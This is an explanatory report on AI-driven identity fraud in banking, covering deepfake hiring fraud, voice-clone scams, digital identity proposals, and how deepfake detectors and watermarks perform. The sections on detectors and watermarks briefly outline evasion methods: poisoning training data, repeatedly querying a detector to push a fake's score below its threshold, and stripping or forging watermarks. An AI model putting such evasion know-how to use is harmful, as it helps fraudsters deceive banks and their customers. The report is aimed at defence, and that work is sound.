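Firms should check job candidates at least as carefully as new customers, with an identity document, a live face check and protection against injection attacks. A background check alone isn't enough, because a candidate who has stolen someone's identity also benefits from that person's clean record. FinCEN wrote its red flags for customers, but recruiters could use most of them. A candidate whose camera keeps failing, or whose device is in an unexpected country, needs a closer look, preferably in person and before the firm sends out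 a laptop.

Comparing applications can also help. One FS-ISAC member used shared intelligence to work out that a single person was behind 12 applications, each of which might have looked fine by itself. This is similar to NIST's search for one face under several names. Comparing applications can work even if nobody can tell which pictures are fake.

### What only governments can supply

Banks check photographs of licences partly because few American customers can send better proof of identity. In March 2026 the Financial Services Sector Coordinating Council (FSSCC), an industry body, released two papers on this problem, produced with the ABA and the Better Identity Coalition. More than 130 experts contributed over 18 months, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *A partnership to help financial services firms address Gen AI-related cyber risks*.

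The first paper, written for banks, describes ten tactics and includes a maturity model for identity controls, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FSSCC releases additional AI resources for financial institutions* (2026). It groups the tactics into deepfake impersonation, synthetic identities (which mix real and invented details), and AI agents that automate fraud such as account takeovers. FS-ISAC's taxonomy has no category for AI agents. The maturity model should also help small banks, because it gives firms at each level of sophistication steps to start with, whereas FS-ISAC leaves firms to rank the threats themselves.

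The second paper adds more because it makes 20 recommendations to governments, whereas FS-ISAC's controls are all for firms. In the United States, only government agencies can issue authoritative identity documents, and digital versions are still scarce. Help Net Security's *Financial groups lay out a plan to fight AI identity attacks* (2026) gives the fullest account of the proposals.

The most important defence is probably the mobile driving licence, a digital licence that relies on a cryptographic key. A fraudster can copy the look of a plastic licence, but no picture or video, however realistic, contains the key. The bank can check the key instead of judging a photograph. An impostor could still get a genuine digital licence, but would have to fool the state into issuing it.

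The groups also want wider use of a Social Security Administration service that checks applicants' details against its records. Only some credit-related financial services can use it now. The proposal would open it to more account openings and to background checks, so it could also help with hiring. The service should be good at exposing invented identities, but a fraudster with a real person's complete details could still pass. NIST therefore says that knowing a Social Security number isn't evidence of identity.

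Other proposals would have the Postal Service check identities in person and NIST update its guidance on liveness detection. The in-person checks could be especially useful to online banks and remote employers with no local office.

States also need money to issue digital licences. A bill from Congressmen Pete Sessions and Bill Foster would have the Treasury give them grants to do so, according to CFOtech US's *Banks issue warning over AI-powered identity fraud risks* (2026). Banks need regulators to confirm that the new credentials satisfy existing rules. The Treasury has told Congress it will issue guidance on this, but in July 2026 Benda was still asking for "clear regulatory treatment of modern credentials".

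Some members of the Better Identity Coalition, including Apple, Google, Okta and Experian, have a commercial interest in digital identity, but the case for cryptographic credentials is still strong. Weak identity checks were already a problem in 2021, when 42% of the suspicious activity reports that banks filed involved compromised identity or authentication, according to Help Net Security. The groups chose measures they think governments can achieve in two to three years, so banks will still be judging photographs for some time.

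### The real customer and the fake relative

Even a perfect identity check would not have protected a Los Angeles father from a voice-clone scam, because he was the bank's real customer and wanted to withdraw the money. According to BID Daily Newsletter's *Voice Clones and Bank Fraud* (2026), a caller using a clone of his son's voice claimed to have been in a car accident and to need $25,000 for bail. The father withdrew the money and gave it to a man posing as his son's lawyer.

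FS-ISAC mentions this kind of scam, but its social engineering controls are mainly for a firm's own staff and meetings, and a callback would only have reached the deceived father. FinCEN also describes the scam, but none of its nine red flags concerns a deceived customer. One flag, rapid transactions in a new account, might expose an account that receives a transfer, but the Los Angeles fraudsters took cash. The FSSCC's policy paper proposes a public campaign about deepfakes, which might warn some families in advance.

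According to Benda's testimony, bank staff learn to look for unusual withdrawals, payments to new recipients, extreme urgency, demands for secrecy, and customers taking instructions over the phone. Asking what the money is for may not work, because scammers coach customers to lie about it and to distrust the bank. The ABA is therefore training staff to help customers "step outside the criminal's narrative".

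Benda recommends that families agree on a private password in advance, though a frightened parent may forget to ask for it. The parent can instead hang up and call the relative on their usual number, which needs no preparation.

It is unclear how often bank staff stop these scams. Benda cites an ABA poll in which 96% of people who had received a fraud alert found it valuable, but the poll didn't measure how much money the alerts saved.

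A bank that suspects a scam also has to decide whether to delay a customer's payment. Benda wants Congress to protect banks from liability when they delay suspicious payments in good faith, and to pass a new law on sharing fraud information. The Dallas Fed notes that banks can already share customer and transaction data under Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act. Benda objects that this scheme is voluntary and was designed to combat money laundering and terrorism, not for fast exchanges with phone companies and online platforms.

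The ABA represents banks, which would benefit from less liability even if customers' losses didn't fall. Still, a short delay could give a family time to find out that their relative isn't in jail. In Los Angeles, a teller could have asked the father to call his son before giving him the cash.

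## Choosing detection tools and marking genuine media

Callbacks and passkeys work whether or not a voice is synthetic, so detection software is mainly for cases where someone has to judge the recording or picture itself, such as a new applicant's selfie or a video of the chief executive on social media. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested commercial tools in *Fit for Purpose?* and noted that several companies claimed accuracy of more than 98%. Four of the nine image tools they tested scored below 65%.

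### What a detector's score means

Developers build a detector by training software on files known to be real or fake until it gives the fakes high scores and the real files low ones, usually between 0 and 1. The software learns to detect statistical traces that deepfake tools leave. A file that scores 0.8 looks more like the fakes in the training data than one that scores 0.3, but it doesn't necessarily have an 80% chance of being fake.

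As with voice matching, someone then has to set the threshold for raising an alarm. Lowering it catches more fakes but also flags more genuine files. *VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) tested five commercial services on 100 difficult images, 79 of them fake, with the threshold at 0.5. The services caught between 25% and 99% of the fakes. TruthScan caught only 35%, although it scored the fake higher in about 92% of the possible pairs of one fake and one real image. It ranked the images well, but the threshold was too high for them, so a bank could have caught more fakes by lowering it.

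Neural Defend's service ranked first, though it flagged three of the 21 real images as fake. Buyers should be careful with that ranking, because the paper's first author, Sharayu N. Deshmukh, has the same name as a co-author of Neural Defend's test report.

Accuracy alone is a poor guide, since a program that called every image in this test fake would score 79%. Researchers mostly use two other measures:

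- AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen fake scores higher than a randomly chosen real file. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.
- The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the detector misses the same share of fakes as it wrongly flags of real files. Zero is perfect, and guessing gives 50%.

### Attacks on detectors and flaws in their design

If an attacker slips fakes labelled as genuine into a detector's training data, the detector will let similar fakes through. A bank could accidentally cause the same problem by retraining a detector on its own calls, because any voice clone that had passed as a customer would count as a genuine example.

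An attacker can also keep altering a fake until its score drops below the detector's threshold. This is easiest with unlimited attempts, so FS-ISAC recommends limiting how often anyone can query the detector. The limit also makes it harder for an attacker to train a copy of the detector on its answers and test fakes against the copy in private. Other attacks reveal whether a particular person's recording was in the training data, which is a privacy problem even if no fake gets through. A compromised software library can undermine even a well-built detector. FS-ISAC recommends vetting libraries, tightly controlling training data, and including simulated attacks in training and testing.

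A detector trained on limited or outdated data can fail even when no one attacks it, because new deepfake tools leave different traces from old ones. An employee who sees a score of 0.87 with no explanation can't tell whether a cloned voice or a bad phone line caused it.

Tuning also affects a detector's accuracy. In *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025) used better training settings to raise a simple image detector's accuracy on recent fakes from about 63% to 81%, close to the 82% that the best commercial product scored on the same images.

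### Laboratory scores and real deepfakes

Those images come from *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the best-known test of detectors on deepfakes in circulation. It includes 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that people had flagged as suspicious in 2024. Freely available detectors that had done almost perfectly on older academic data did little better than guessing on this material.

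Li, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *ML-ITW*, did something similar for voices, using clips of 180 public figures in 14 languages from seven social platforms. All 11 detectors they tested had equal error rates between 40% and 50%. Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026), in *DF26*, used seven recent video generators to make 2,420 clips of people speaking in public. These fakes never circulated, but they can test how detectors perform on generators newer than their training data.

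| Detector | Media | Measure | Older laboratory data | Newer or circulating fakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenConViT | Video | AUC | 0.96 | 0.63 (Deepfake-Eval-2024) |
| AASIST | Audio | AUC | 1.00 | 0.43 (Deepfake-Eval-2024) |
| NPR | Images | AUC | 0.98 | 0.53 (Deepfake-Eval-2024) |
| XLSR+AASIST | Audio | Equal error rate | 0.15% | 49.40% (ML-ITW) |
| DFD-FCG | Video | AUC | 0.94 | 0.50 (DF26) |

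People are no substitute, as they recognized only 52.6% of the DF26 fakes.

A bank would probably get better results than the table shows, because the table covers free research models, most of them trained on old fakes. When Chandra and colleagues retrained AASIST on part of their collection, its AUC on the rest rose from 0.43 to 0.91. Much of the problem is therefore outdated training data, which a vendor can fix for a while with newer data.

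The best commercial products in the same study reached 78% accuracy on video, 82% on images and 89% on audio. The audio figure may be too high, because the researchers used commercial detectors to help label some of the clips. In Lin and colleagues' test on political deepfakes, Reality Defender reached 93.5% on images, but all three commercial tools did worse on video than a program that labels every video fake.

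Newer products are better, though the gap remains. In *Benchmarking Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (November 2026), Selvarajan, Verma and colleagues at Neural Defend report that the company's voice detector had an equal error rate of 0.14% on a large laboratory set and 11.05% on the ML-ITW clips. At its normal threshold, the detector caught 79% of the ML-ITW fakes and wrongly flagged 4.3% of the real speech. Lowering the threshold wouldn't help much, because half of the fakes it missed scored 0.007 or less.

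Some of the detailed results are more useful to a bank than the headline figures. Simulated phone compression hardly affected ARCAS. But when the testers played fakes through a loudspeaker and re-recorded them, its detection rate fell from 99.8% to 57.6%. A fraudster can do the same by holding a phone up to a speaker. In another test, ARCAS flagged 22.3% of genuine Polish speech as fake, while no other language exceeded 4.4%.

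FS-ISAC is right to tell firms to test vendors' models themselves. A bank should test with recordings from its own phone lines, in its customers' languages, and with fakes made using current tools, including some played through a loudspeaker. It should measure the share of fakes missed and the share of genuine files flagged at the threshold it will use, and repeat the test as new deepfake tools appear.

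### Why most alarms would be false

Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms if deepfakes are rare. Suppose a bank receives 1,000,000 calls and 100 of them are fake. A detector that catches 95% of fakes and wrongly flags 1% of genuine calls will raise 95 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than 1 in 100 alarms will be correct.

The first row of the table shows this example, and the next two use error rates that Neural Defend reports for its own products. The 0.1% rate comes from *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026), which reports that the company's detectors made three errors in a private test of 4,524 files. The last row assumes that two detectors like the one in the first row make mistakes independently, and that the alarm sounds only if both flag the call.

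| Detector | Fakes caught out of 100 | Genuine calls flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 95%, flags 1% of genuine calls | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| ARCAS 290M's rates on ML-ITW | 79 | about 42,600 | 0.2% |
| Neural Defend's rates on the private test | 100 | about 1,000 | 9.1% |
| Two independent detectors, both must agree | 90 | about 100 | 47% |

The last row supports FS-ISAC's advice to use a variety of detectors, but real detectors are often trained on similar data and make the same mistakes, so the gain in practice would be smaller. The bank also has to decide what to do when two detectors disagree. If it treated an alarm from either one as enough to flag a call, it would catch nearly every fake but also flag almost 20,000 genuine calls.

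Running the detector only on the riskiest calls is a cheaper improvement. Suppose that 10,000 of the million callers ask to pay a new account, and that 80 of the 100 fakes are among them. The original detector would then raise 76 true alarms and about 99 false ones, so 43% of alarms would be real. The other 20 fakes would go unchecked, but they would not be asking for the riskiest kind of payment.

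The bank's response to an alarm matters as much as the number of alarms. Blocking 9,999 honest callers would be terrible, but asking them to approve the transaction with a passkey would be a small nuisance. If the bank already requires a passkey for every such transaction, it can follow FS-ISAC's other advice and do without the detector for those transactions.

False alarms will also affect some customers more than others. Those who speak through assistive devices may find the alarms "frustrating and insulting", as FS-ISAC puts it. Better detectors won't help, because many of these devices produce synthetic speech, which banks shouldn't treat as proof of fraud. A bank should include these customers when it tests a product and set up their extra authentication in advance.

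A perfect detector would also flag videos from the Sydney adviser who openly cloned himself, though nobody was deceived. He says clients love it, according to the headline of the Australian Financial Review story that FS-ISAC cites.

### Watermarks and signed records

The other approach is to mark media when someone makes or publishes it. Google's SynthID, for example, slightly alters pictures from Google's AI tools to embed a watermark. Finding that watermark is good evidence that one of those tools made the picture.

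With C2PA metadata, the publisher signs the file's record with a secret cryptographic key, and the signature stops matching if anyone alters the content or the record. A valid signature therefore shows who signed the file and that nobody has changed it since. Neither kind of mark proves that the content is true, since an executive can lie in a signed video.

A missing mark doesn't prove that media is genuine or fake, because most genuine media has never had one, many deepfake tools don't add one, and anyone can strip a C2PA record by saving the picture in another form. Lin and colleagues worry that labelling schemes could make things worse if people assume that unlabelled content is trustworthy.

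In 2024 FS-ISAC called watermarking "very much a nascent control". Since then, its use has grown faster than its security has improved. *SynthID-Image* (2025) describes Google's watermark as working at internet scale, but the watermark's stated aim is to make bulk attacks impractical for people without access to the system, not to stop a determined expert with full access. Google's developers say the mark survives cropping and compression, but *Beyond Generation* (2026) cites research in which basic edits weakened it.

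Tests of other watermarks are discouraging:

- *Towards Robust Content Watermarking Against Removal and Forgery Attacks* (2026) reports that known attacks could almost completely destroy several image watermarks. With a single leaked image, an attacker could also forge the mark on other pictures.
- Chernin and Fetaya (2026), in *CRAW*, note that existing audio watermarks fail under some kinds of compression and noise removal that are routine in storing and sending sound.
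- Juvela (2026), in *Cross-Codec Robustness in Speech Watermarking*, also found speech watermarks vulnerable when software re-synthesizes the sound.

Both audio papers propose sturdier designs, and Juvela's results were promising even against compression methods not used in training. FS-ISAC suggests putting several copies or layers of a watermark in a file and hiring people to attack the watermark before relying on it.

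A bank also has to consider whether fraudsters would try to remove a mark or forge it. They would remove one that labels media as AI-generated, but forge one that identifies the bank's own releases. Some watermarks resist only one of these attacks. According to *Attack-Resistant Watermarking for AIGC Image Forensics via Diffusion-based Semantic Deflection* (2026), Stable Signature resists forgery but is easy to remove, while Gaussian Shading resists removal but is easy to forge. For official releases, resistance to forgery matters more, and a C2PA signature is probably the better choice because a fraudster can't copy it onto a new video without the bank's key.

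### False statements and fake news

FS-ISAC relies on marking public releases and monitoring social media to counter fakes like the fake Pentagon explosion of 22 May 2023. Its scenario describes a deepfake video, but the Pentagon fake was a still image that experts thought AI had probably made (Michigan Public, 2023).

The market recovered within minutes. DP Tribune reports that the Dow fell 80 points between 10:06 and 10:10 a.m., close to FS-ISAC's figure of 85, and recovered when news of the hoax spread at around 10:13. The Express Tribune's *Fake image of Pentagon blast sparks US stock market panic* (2023) reports that the S&P 500, a broader share index, was back in positive territory by 10:11. The fact-checking site Snopes writes only that the picture "may have" moved the market.

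The local fire department denied the explosion just before 10:30, according to Kertscher, a reporter at the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Prices had already recovered by then. Online investigators had noticed that the fence blended into the crowd barriers and that nobody else was posting pictures of an explosion in a busy city. Marking official releases would not have helped here, because the picture wasn't presented as coming from the Pentagon. A false rumour about a bank's solvency might be much harder to disprove, since nobody can check it by looking outside.

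Fake investment advice is a slower problem. India's Bombay Stock Exchange (BSE) warned about deepfakes of its chief executive, Sundararaman Ramamurthy, in April 2024 and again on 12 January 2026. The January video promised viewers that "you will have Rs 8 million by 2027" and urged them to join a WhatsApp channel, according to Daily Excelsior's *BSE cautions investors against deepfake video of its CEO recommending stocks*. BSE said it was having the video removed and preparing legal action. By late April, it was warning about the fourth such video in four months, according to OECD's *BSE Warns of Repeated Deepfake Scams Targeting Investors* (2026).

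Brand monitoring can help a firm find such videos sooner and ask platforms to remove them, but BSE's experience suggests that removal doesn't stop new ones. Monitoring public posts also won't show what happens after victims move to a private WhatsApp channel. A firm can ask its chief executive whether a video of them is real, so it doesn't need a detector for that. Software is more useful for finding suspicious clips among thousands of posts.

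Signed releases help journalists, platforms and careful investors confirm that an announcement is real. This may become more valuable as people grow more suspicious in general. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026), listeners correctly accepted 64.1% of genuine recordings, down from 72.7% in 2021. But someone tempted by 8 million rupees is unlikely to check a video's metadata. For such people, BSE's best message is probably its simplest one, that its officials aren't allowed to give stock tips, so any video in which one does is a fraud.

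FS-ISAC's last example of a faked public figure may not involve a deepfake. FS-ISAC says callers used deepfakes of Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelensky to trick Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell and European Central Bank president Christine Lagarde, then released clips of the calls. It gives no evidence that deepfakes were used, and CNN, which it cites, reported Powell's call as a prank. A human impersonator might have fooled Powell and Lagarde without AI, particularly if they didn't know Zelensky's voice well. A synthetic speech detector wouldn't catch a human mimic, but calling Zelensky's office back on a known number would have exposed either kind of fake.
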